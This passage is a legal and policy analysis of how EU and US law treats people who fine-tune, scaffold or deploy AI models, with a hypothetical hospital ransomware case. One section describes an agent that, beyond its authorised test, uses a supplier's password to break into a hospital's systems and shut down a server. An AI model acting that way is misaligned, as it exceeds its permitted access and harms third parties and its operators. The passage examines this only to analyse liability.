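Article 25 suits tools and scaffolds better than the one-third test because it depends on what has changed in the finished system. But the high-risk list is mainly meant to protect safety and fundamental rights in areas such as work, education and policing. An agent is not high-risk merely because it is good at finding software flaws or operating protein-design programs.

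The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, also delayed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not change, so most of its other provisions now apply. Until the high-risk rules start, Article 25 has little practical effect on modifiers.

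Once the high-risk rules begin, most systems already in use will come under them only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore make an old system subject to the rules by giving it a new model or a much more capable scaffold.

### The ban on systems that make sexual images

The amendments also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers providers who supply a system for making such material or without reasonable measures to prevent it from being made, and deployers who use a system to make it. It applies to images, video and audio.

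This ban has no computation threshold, so it can apply to a "nudify" app built on a lightly fine-tuned model. It is less clear how it applies to someone who uploads only a LoRA file, since the file does nothing without a base model and may not count as an AI system by itself. A private individual who makes such images at home seems to fall outside the Act's definition of a deployer, which leaves that case to criminal law.

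Deployers have a separate duty to disclose that realistic AI-generated images, audio or video are artificial. Disclosure helps people who might otherwise be deceived, but it does little for a person shown in a fake sexual image, who is harmed even if everyone knows it is fake.

### California and New York

In the United States, the states have legislated first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced models, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that covered modification in much more detail.

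SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have become a developer too if they used at least 3×10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that level, the fine-tuned model would have counted as a "derivative" of the original, as would a copy combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

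The bill therefore covered scaffolds and small fine-tunes by making the original developer responsible for them. Supporters could argue that the company with the most money and knowledge should plan for foreseeable changes. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not control what other people did with their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

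A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. An outsider who modifies the model counts as a frontier developer only if they use that much computation themselves. The law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of care over derivatives.

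New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model, which most fine-tuning laws would not cover, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. But its duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a small company that distilled one would have been exempt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

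| Law | Status | When an outside modifier becomes a developer | Smaller modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Fine-tuning with at least 3×10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | Original developer must take reasonable care |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Using more than 10²⁶ operations itself | No duty on the modifier |
| RAISE Act (New York), as first passed | Signed in December 2025 with amendments to follow | Training or distilling a frontier model, with over $100 million spent on training in total | No duty on the modifier |

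The 10²²-operation fine-tuning run from the EU example would need 3,000 times as much compute to reach SB 1047's threshold and 10,000 times as much to reach SB 53's. A hacking group that adds tools to a commercial model would also fall far below both thresholds.

### The three federal bills

Congress has not yet passed a general law on advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, would require developers to assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with larger developers facing greater duties. Franklin said the bill focuses only on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would therefore not cover most of those who modify or deploy models.

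Two later proposals go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Both proposals, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

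These accounts place duties on developers, but none specifically on people who modify or deploy a model. The MONITOR Act's effect on modifiers would depend on whether a changed model needs new approval. Requiring approval for every change could put a small fine-tune through the same process as a new frontier model, but if no change required it, a company could get approval for a weak version and improve it afterwards.

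None of the three was law in early December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. None of the 11 AI bills approved by House committees had reached the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce it again.

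### Regulating modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the risks of modification: regulating modifiers, making original developers limit the risks, and relying on guidance and existing law. A government can combine these approaches.

Regulating modifiers would let officials act against the person who made a dangerous change, even if the original developer could not or would not intervene. Well-meaning modifiers would also know what the law requires of them. They might have to register, update the original model's documentation, test the modified version or report incidents. Registration alone would help regulators, who know little about who modifies models and how.

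The drawback of regulating everyone who modifies a model is the number of people involved. A rule that covered every altered model on Hugging Face would affect hundreds of thousands of files, most of them harmless. Large companies can hire lawyers and testers, but a start-up may have to abandon a useful product or ignore the law. Either result could strengthen the largest companies. There may also be too few experts to do the required tests properly.

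A small modifier may be unable to judge the risk even with enough money. Someone who fine-tunes a model through an API cannot inspect its weights and may not know what data it was originally trained on or which safeguards the fine-tuning has weakened. Williams and colleagues suggest reducing the burden by letting modifiers build on the original developer's work. For example, a modifier could show that a change stays within the limits of the original safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This works only if the original developer has made a safety case and shares it.

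### Making original developers limit the risk

The second option keeps the number of regulated companies small and gives the work to those best able to pay for it. The law could require developers to test likely modifications, leave a safety margin, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning and tell modifiers which changes are unsafe. Many developers already do some of this, so a legal requirement would mainly bring the others up to the same standard.

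Regulating only the original developer would leave regulators with no direct power over the modifier. It could also create a loophole, because a developer forbidden to train on certain dangerous material could set up a separate company to do that training. Williams and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by holding responsible whoever has economic control over the work.

A developer that faces penalties for other people's modifications may also forbid too many of them. It could close its fine-tuning service, refuse access to small firms or keep customers' conversations for longer than necessary. Small firms would then bear much of the burden of a rule that did not formally apply to them. Several of the requirements are also impractical for open-weight models.

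### Guidance and existing law

Voluntary guidance is quick to issue and easy to change. A government could advise modifiers to choose models with good documentation, record their changes, test those that seem risky and report problems. Officials could then see which measures work before making any of them compulsory. Existing law can also hold people liable for harm after it happens, without anyone having to predict every dangerous modification.

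Relying on guidance and lawsuits costs small firms the least, but it gives regulators no power to stop a dangerous modification before someone gets hurt. Criminals will certainly ignore the guidance, and careless modifiers can too. Lawsuits are slow, and a victim may be unable to prove which model caused the harm or whether anyone had modified it.

### Lessons from medicines and aircraft

Regulators in other industries already oversee changes to approved products. In Europe, a drug company only has to notify the regulator of a minor change to an approved medicine, but needs permission for a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that makes a generic version must show that it is equivalent to the original. Similar rules for AI would let most fine-tunes proceed with little or no paperwork, but would require anyone who made a major change to show that the model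 was still as safe as before.

In aviation, a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. If it adds new wing tips to save fuel, for instance, it must test both the wing tips and their effect on the whole aircraft. A more extensive redesign may need a new type certificate. Williams and colleagues conclude from this that an assessment of a modified model should look at how the change affects the whole system.

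That principle would cover tools and scaffolds, which tests based on computation don't count. A search engine and a command line may both be harmless, but connecting them to a strong hacking model can change what the model can do. Aviation regulators judge a modification by its effect on the aircraft, regardless of how much the company spent designing it.

The comparisons with medicines and aircraft have limits. Regulators approve a medicine or aircraft before anyone sells it, so they can compare a modified version with the one they approved. Most foundation models have no such approval. Aircraft are also expensive, traceable and few in number, while anyone can copy a model and alter it in private. A good certification system could guide honest companies, but it would not stop people who never intended to apply for a certificate.

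### A narrower rule for modifiers

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and using any new law that covers original developers to require them to plan for modifications. Governments would meanwhile monitor harm from modified models and regulate modifiers directly only if these measures left unacceptable risks. Williams and colleagues sketch such a rule, which would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model. It would impose duties on those who knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reason to believe that their modification could create unacceptable risk.

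One such reason would be a warning from the original developer. Others would be a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computation, perhaps 10% of the amount that brings an original model under the law. If the legal threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for modifications would be 10²⁴, and a run of 10²² would be far too small to meet it. But a large gain in hacking ability could count whether it came from fine-tuning, tools or a scaffold. The modifier would have to register and then show either that the risk remained acceptable or that new safeguards had reduced it.

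This fits the evidence on capability gains better than a computation limit alone, but is harder to apply. Nobody can measure the improvement until the modification is made, and a small firm may not know that a feature it built for office work also helps with hacking. Among the alternatives, a limit on fine-tuning data would miss scaffolds, and a rise in running costs would reveal some long-running agents but not a cheap fine-tune. Compute-equivalent gain would cover every method, but is too hard to measure reliably.

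A workable rule for small firms would need cheap screening tests, ideally supplied by the regulator or the original developer, and would require expensive testing only for the few models that raise concern. The rule would also have to specify the token budget and scaffold for those tests, because otherwise the same modification might be legal or illegal depending on who tested it.

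## When is a modifier or deployer liable for harm?

Anyone who commits a crime with a modified model is liable for the resulting harm. A modifier is usually liable only if it failed to take reasonable care against a misuse it should have foreseen. The original developer faces the same test, but its connection to the harm is less direct. Most of these rules are older than AI, and no court appears to have applied them yet to an attack that someone carried out with another company's scaffold.

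In a hypothetical case, a small American firm sells a security-testing scaffold built on a commercial model accessed through an API. The scaffold scans a network, tries known weaknesses and reports which ones worked. A customer signs up under a false name, uses the scaffold against a hospital and locks the hospital's records for ransom. The hospital loses $4 million in repairs and cancelled operations, and delayed treatment leaves one patient with a lasting injury. The customer is the deployer, the firm is the modifier, and the company that trained the model is the original developer.

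### Suing the customer

The hospital's claim against the customer is legally simple. The customer broke in on purpose, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue an intruder for their losses, including when the attack disrupts medical care. The hospital has to prove who was behind the account and how much the attack cost. But the customer may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

The hospital will therefore turn to the firm and the original developer, which it can find and which may be insured. The Act doesn't help, because it rules out claims for negligently designed software. That leaves state tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs done to them. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, RAND, 2024) surveys this law for AI developers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan,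 2026) later concluded that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them. To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

### Did the firm owe the hospital a duty of care?

A negligence claim does not require a contract, so it doesn't matter that the hospital never dealt with the firm. According to the legal website Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty mainly covers physical injury and property damage. It covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and most of the hospital's $4 million loss is financial. The hospital could argue that locked records are damaged property, but American courts are divided on whether data counts as property. The patient was physically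 injured, and so may have a better claim against the firm than the hospital does.

Courts can also decide that an ordinary business owes no duty to the victims of its customers' misconduct. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether buyers have a driving licence. The firm would argue that it is in the same position, since honest security teams regularly buy such tools. But a scaffold that breaks into networks poses a more specialised danger than a car, and its seller can ask each customer to prove that they control the network they want to test.

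### How much care is reasonable?

American judges sometimes describe carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose checking who controls a network costs the firm $50 per customer and would stop half of all attacks. If, without the check, one customer in 5,000 would carry out an attack that causes $3 million of harm, the check prevents an average of $300 of harm per customer, so leaving it out is careless. If only one customer in 500,000 would do so, the check prevents an average of $3 of harm per customer, and the firm can reasonably skip it.

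Courts rarely have such numbers, so they look at what similar firms do and what the defendant knew or should have known. Before 2025, the firm might have argued that nobody expected criminals to run whole attacks through an agent. That argument is much harder to make now that Anthropic and AWS have published detailed accounts of such attacks.

### When a criminal comes between the firm and the harm

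The hospital must also show that the attack would probably have failed, or never have happened, if the firm had taken proper care. This is close to the question that uplift measures. Let *p₁* be the attacker's chance of success with the scaffold and *p₀* the chance with the next best tool. If the attacker would have tried either way, and the scaffold never turns a success into a failure, the probability that it made the difference in a successful attack is

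$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If the scaffold raised the chance of success from 20% to 70%, the chance that the attack would have failed without it is about 71%. A civil court normally requires only more than 50%, so the hospital would win on this point. If the attacker already had a 50% chance with free software, the figure is about 29% and the hospital would lose. The hospital therefore has to show that the scaffold more than doubled the chance of success, which could be difficult because a good scaffold often beats another by only a few percentage points. The hospital's case is much stronger if the customer was a novice who would not have attempted the attack with anything else.

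The firm will then argue that the customer's crime broke the chain of causation. Someone else's deliberate crime often relieves a careless party of liability, but usually not when the risk of that kind of crime is what made the conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a broken lock on a building's front door may be liable for a burglary, because locks are meant to prevent burglary. Similarly, a firm that fails to check whether a customer controls a network may be liable if the customer attacks someone else's, because preventing such attacks is the main purpose of the check.

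### The original developer's share

Ramakrishnan discusses a similar problem with an honest modifier. A developer gives a university the weights of its newest model, and the university carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. A patient then gets a wrong diagnosis. The university may well be liable, but Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that a court would also make the developer pay, unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness. A foundation model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot foresee them all or easily insure against them. For similar reasons, courts have protected manufacturers of non-defective components that another company built into a defective product.

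The hospital would therefore look for a warning that the original developer missed. A developer that hosts its model may have plenty of evidence, such as requests that named the hospital's servers or an automatic alert that nobody read. A developer that published the weights has no such records, so the hospital would have to argue that publishing them was careless. The monitoring that helps a developer prevent misuse can also help a claimant prove that the developer should have acted. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find.

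Some people in the industry would exempt the original developer from liability altogether. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, argued in 2024 that liability should apply to specific applications and not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible but does not try to settle how far a developer's liability for misuse should extend.

If several parties are liable, the rule for dividing the damages can matter as much as the verdict. Suppose a court awards the hospital the full $4 million and puts 70% of the blame on the customer, 25% on the firm and 5% on the developer. If each pays only its own share, the hospital can collect $1 million from the firm and $200,000 from the developer, but will probably never collect the customer's $2.8 million. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the full amount from either the firm or the developer,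 which must then try to recover the excess from the others. This gives plaintiffs a reason to sue a wealthy developer even when its share of the blame is small. States differ on which rule applies.

### Is a model or a scaffold a defective product?

Under product liability law, a claimant may not have to prove carelessness. If a product has a manufacturing flaw when it leaves the factory, the maker is liable even if it was careful. For a bad design or a missing warning, the claimant usually has to show that a safer version was reasonable, which brings the test closer to negligence.

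When Ramakrishnan wrote, no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product, and a court that treats it as a service will apply ordinary negligence. Product liability also normally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover many free releases of model weights. Even if the scaffold is a product, it worked as the firm intended, so the hospital would have to argue that the lack of an ownership check was a design defect. That would require much the same evidence as before.

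The original developer could also argue that someone else substantially modified its product. If a factory removes the guard from a saw and a worker loses a finger, the saw's manufacturer may escape liability. States differ on whether this defence still works when the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a template law for states under which the developer remains the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. A company that sells API access so that others can build agents would have trouble arguing that a scaffold was unforeseeable.

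It is also unclear what "substantially" would mean for a model. A scaffold changes no weights, while a LoRA file can change many with little practical effect, so a court would probably need expert evidence about what the whole system can do.

### What courts have decided so far

The first tort cases over foundation models mostly concern chatbots that companies offer directly to the public. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go forward, including product liability claims about the app's design. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. Of the rulings so far, this is probably the closest to the situation of an original developer whose model another company builds on. The judge decided only that the claims could proceed, and in January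 2026 the parties agreed to settle this case and four related ones.

First County Bank's December 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI raises a causation problem closer to the hospital's. According to the complaint, ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and he killed her. In both cases, the victim was not the user, and a violent or criminal act came between the model and the harm. But the firm's scaffold worked as designed, while a chatbot that encourages a delusion has malfunctioned.

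Neither case depends on what an outside modifier did. No court appears to have decided whether the seller of a scaffold owes a duty of care to the people its customers attack, whether fine-tuning a model can relieve its original developer of liability, or whether publishing a model's weights can be negligent.

### When the agent acts on its own

Now suppose the customer is an honest company that wants to test its own network. The agent finds a supplier's password, uses it to enter the hospital's systems and shuts down a server. Nobody wanted this, and both the company and the firm may be tempted to blame the AI.

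The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, restricts that argument by preventing a defendant from claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), so it covers all three parties here.

AB 316 removes a defense but does not make anyone liable. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The company could argue that it had restricted the test to its own addresses and that the scaffold went beyond them. The firm could reply that the company had left a supplier's password unsecured. Neither could end the case merely by showing that no person chose the hospital as a target.

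Ramakrishnan describes a gap that AB 316 does not close. A human who broke into the hospital would have committed an intentional wrong and would owe compensation even for financial losses. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit an intentional wrong, and the careless company behind it may owe no duty of care for purely financial harm. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Under this proposal, claimants could also get such a case to a jury based on the agent's behaviour alone, without first finding proof of what the developer did wrong.

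*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule fits the runaway agent well but the original hospital case poorly, because the customer intended that attack. It is unclear from this summary whether a developer would be liable for actions that became possible only after someone else modified the model.

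### Proposals for stricter liability

Other American proposals would change who pays even when a person is to blame. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may have to pay as much as the developer would have. The deployer could then try to recover the developer's share. This would matter most to businesses that use open-weight models from abroad, since they might have nobody to recover that share from.

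*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed *CLAIM Act* would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026), as filed in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

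Strict liability is the most far-reaching idea. It would make a developer pay for certain harms however careful it had been. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current law does too little to prevent disasters because victims must prove negligence and can seldom win punitive damages. A second model law from the Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm. If the hospital's losses were large enough to qualify under that law, it would not need to find out what the developer had tested.

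Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability for every misuse would go too far. If a model taught programming so well that a novice learned to break into a crypto wallet, the developer would have to pay for the theft, although it gets only a small part of the benefit from honest students. The developer might respond by withholding useful features. Kahn (2026) adds in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source development. An open-weight developer would have to pay for harm from modifications it cannot control. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes reduces these problems but would leave an ordinary ransomware attack to negligence law.

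### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software and AI systems as products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. Member states must put the directive into national law by that date, so claimants will sue under their own country's version.

If the attack had happened in Europe, the injured patient could claim under the directive, but the hospital could not, because only individuals can. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy, discrimination, or property and data used only for professional purposes. Patients whose records the attacker published would need to rely on other law, such as data protection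 rules.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or raises the risk. The test does not consider training computation, so a scaffold can meet it as easily as a fine-tune. A court might also treat the scaffold as a new product and the model as one of its components. The scaffold's manufacturer would then be liable for the whole system, and the original developer would be liable only if the model itself was defective. Free software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a hobbyist who publishes a hacking scaffold is not liable under the directive, but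 a company that puts the same code into a paid product is.

The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant material, such as test results or records of earlier misuse, with protection for trade secrets. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

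The patient would still have to show that the scaffold was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which is hard when a criminal has deliberately misused a working tool. If the patient succeeds, the customer's share of the blame does not reduce what the firm owes.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. For now, the European hospital would have to sue for negligence under national law.

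### Criminal law

The customer has committed computer crime and extortion, regardless of having used a model. Prosecuting the firm is much harder, because most crimes require intent or knowledge rather than carelessness. American prosecutors would generally have to show that the firm meant to help. Britain's Computer Misuse Act goes somewhat further, making it a crime to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A firm would clearly risk prosecution if it sold its scaffold on a criminal forum, but probably not if it sold it to security teams and ignored a few warning signs. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some US senators want to extend civil and criminal liability to the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse.

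If lawmakers ban the modified model itself, no one has to prove intent to harm a particular victim. Williams and colleagues point to a new offence in the UK's Crime and Policing Bill for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. As the government introduced it in February 2025, the offence covered making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a model, with up to five years in prison. Making or possessing the images was already a crime in Britain, but the new offence would let the police act against someone who trains or shares an add-on without having to find any image it produced.

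This approach works for abuse imagery because a model optimised to produce it has no legitimate use for ordinary people. A similar ban on models optimised for hacking would cover the firm's scaffold and many of the tools hospitals use to test their own defences.

### Licences and usage policies

Original developers also try to control misuse by contract. The firm in the hospital case had to accept a usage policy when it opened its API account, and would normally have to apply the main restrictions to its own customers. If someone breaks the policy, the developer can close the account within minutes, which is usually more useful than suing.

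The hospital is not a party to this contract and generally cannot enforce it, but it could use the policy as evidence. A rule against attacking other people's networks suggests that the developer foresaw such attacks, and making no attempt to enforce the rule may count against the developer. Contracts can also shift the cost of a claim. If the firm has promised to cover the developer's legal losses, a small company may end up paying a large one's damages. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void business contracts that transfer a frontier developer's liability to others.

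Once the weights are public, a licence is much weaker. Some licences do not restrict use. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone alter and sell the model. Meta's Llama licences forbid a list of harmful uses, but Meta would seldom learn of a breach on a private computer. Someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to the licence. If copyright does not protect model weights, which is uncertain, the developer may have no claim against that person.

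Even when someone clearly breaches a model's licence, the developer may have little reason to sue, because it would have to prove its own loss when the person harmed was someone else. Licences mainly influence companies with a reputation and assets to protect. A hospital supplier, for example, will read the terms before it builds on a model, and its customers and insurers may insist that it follow them.
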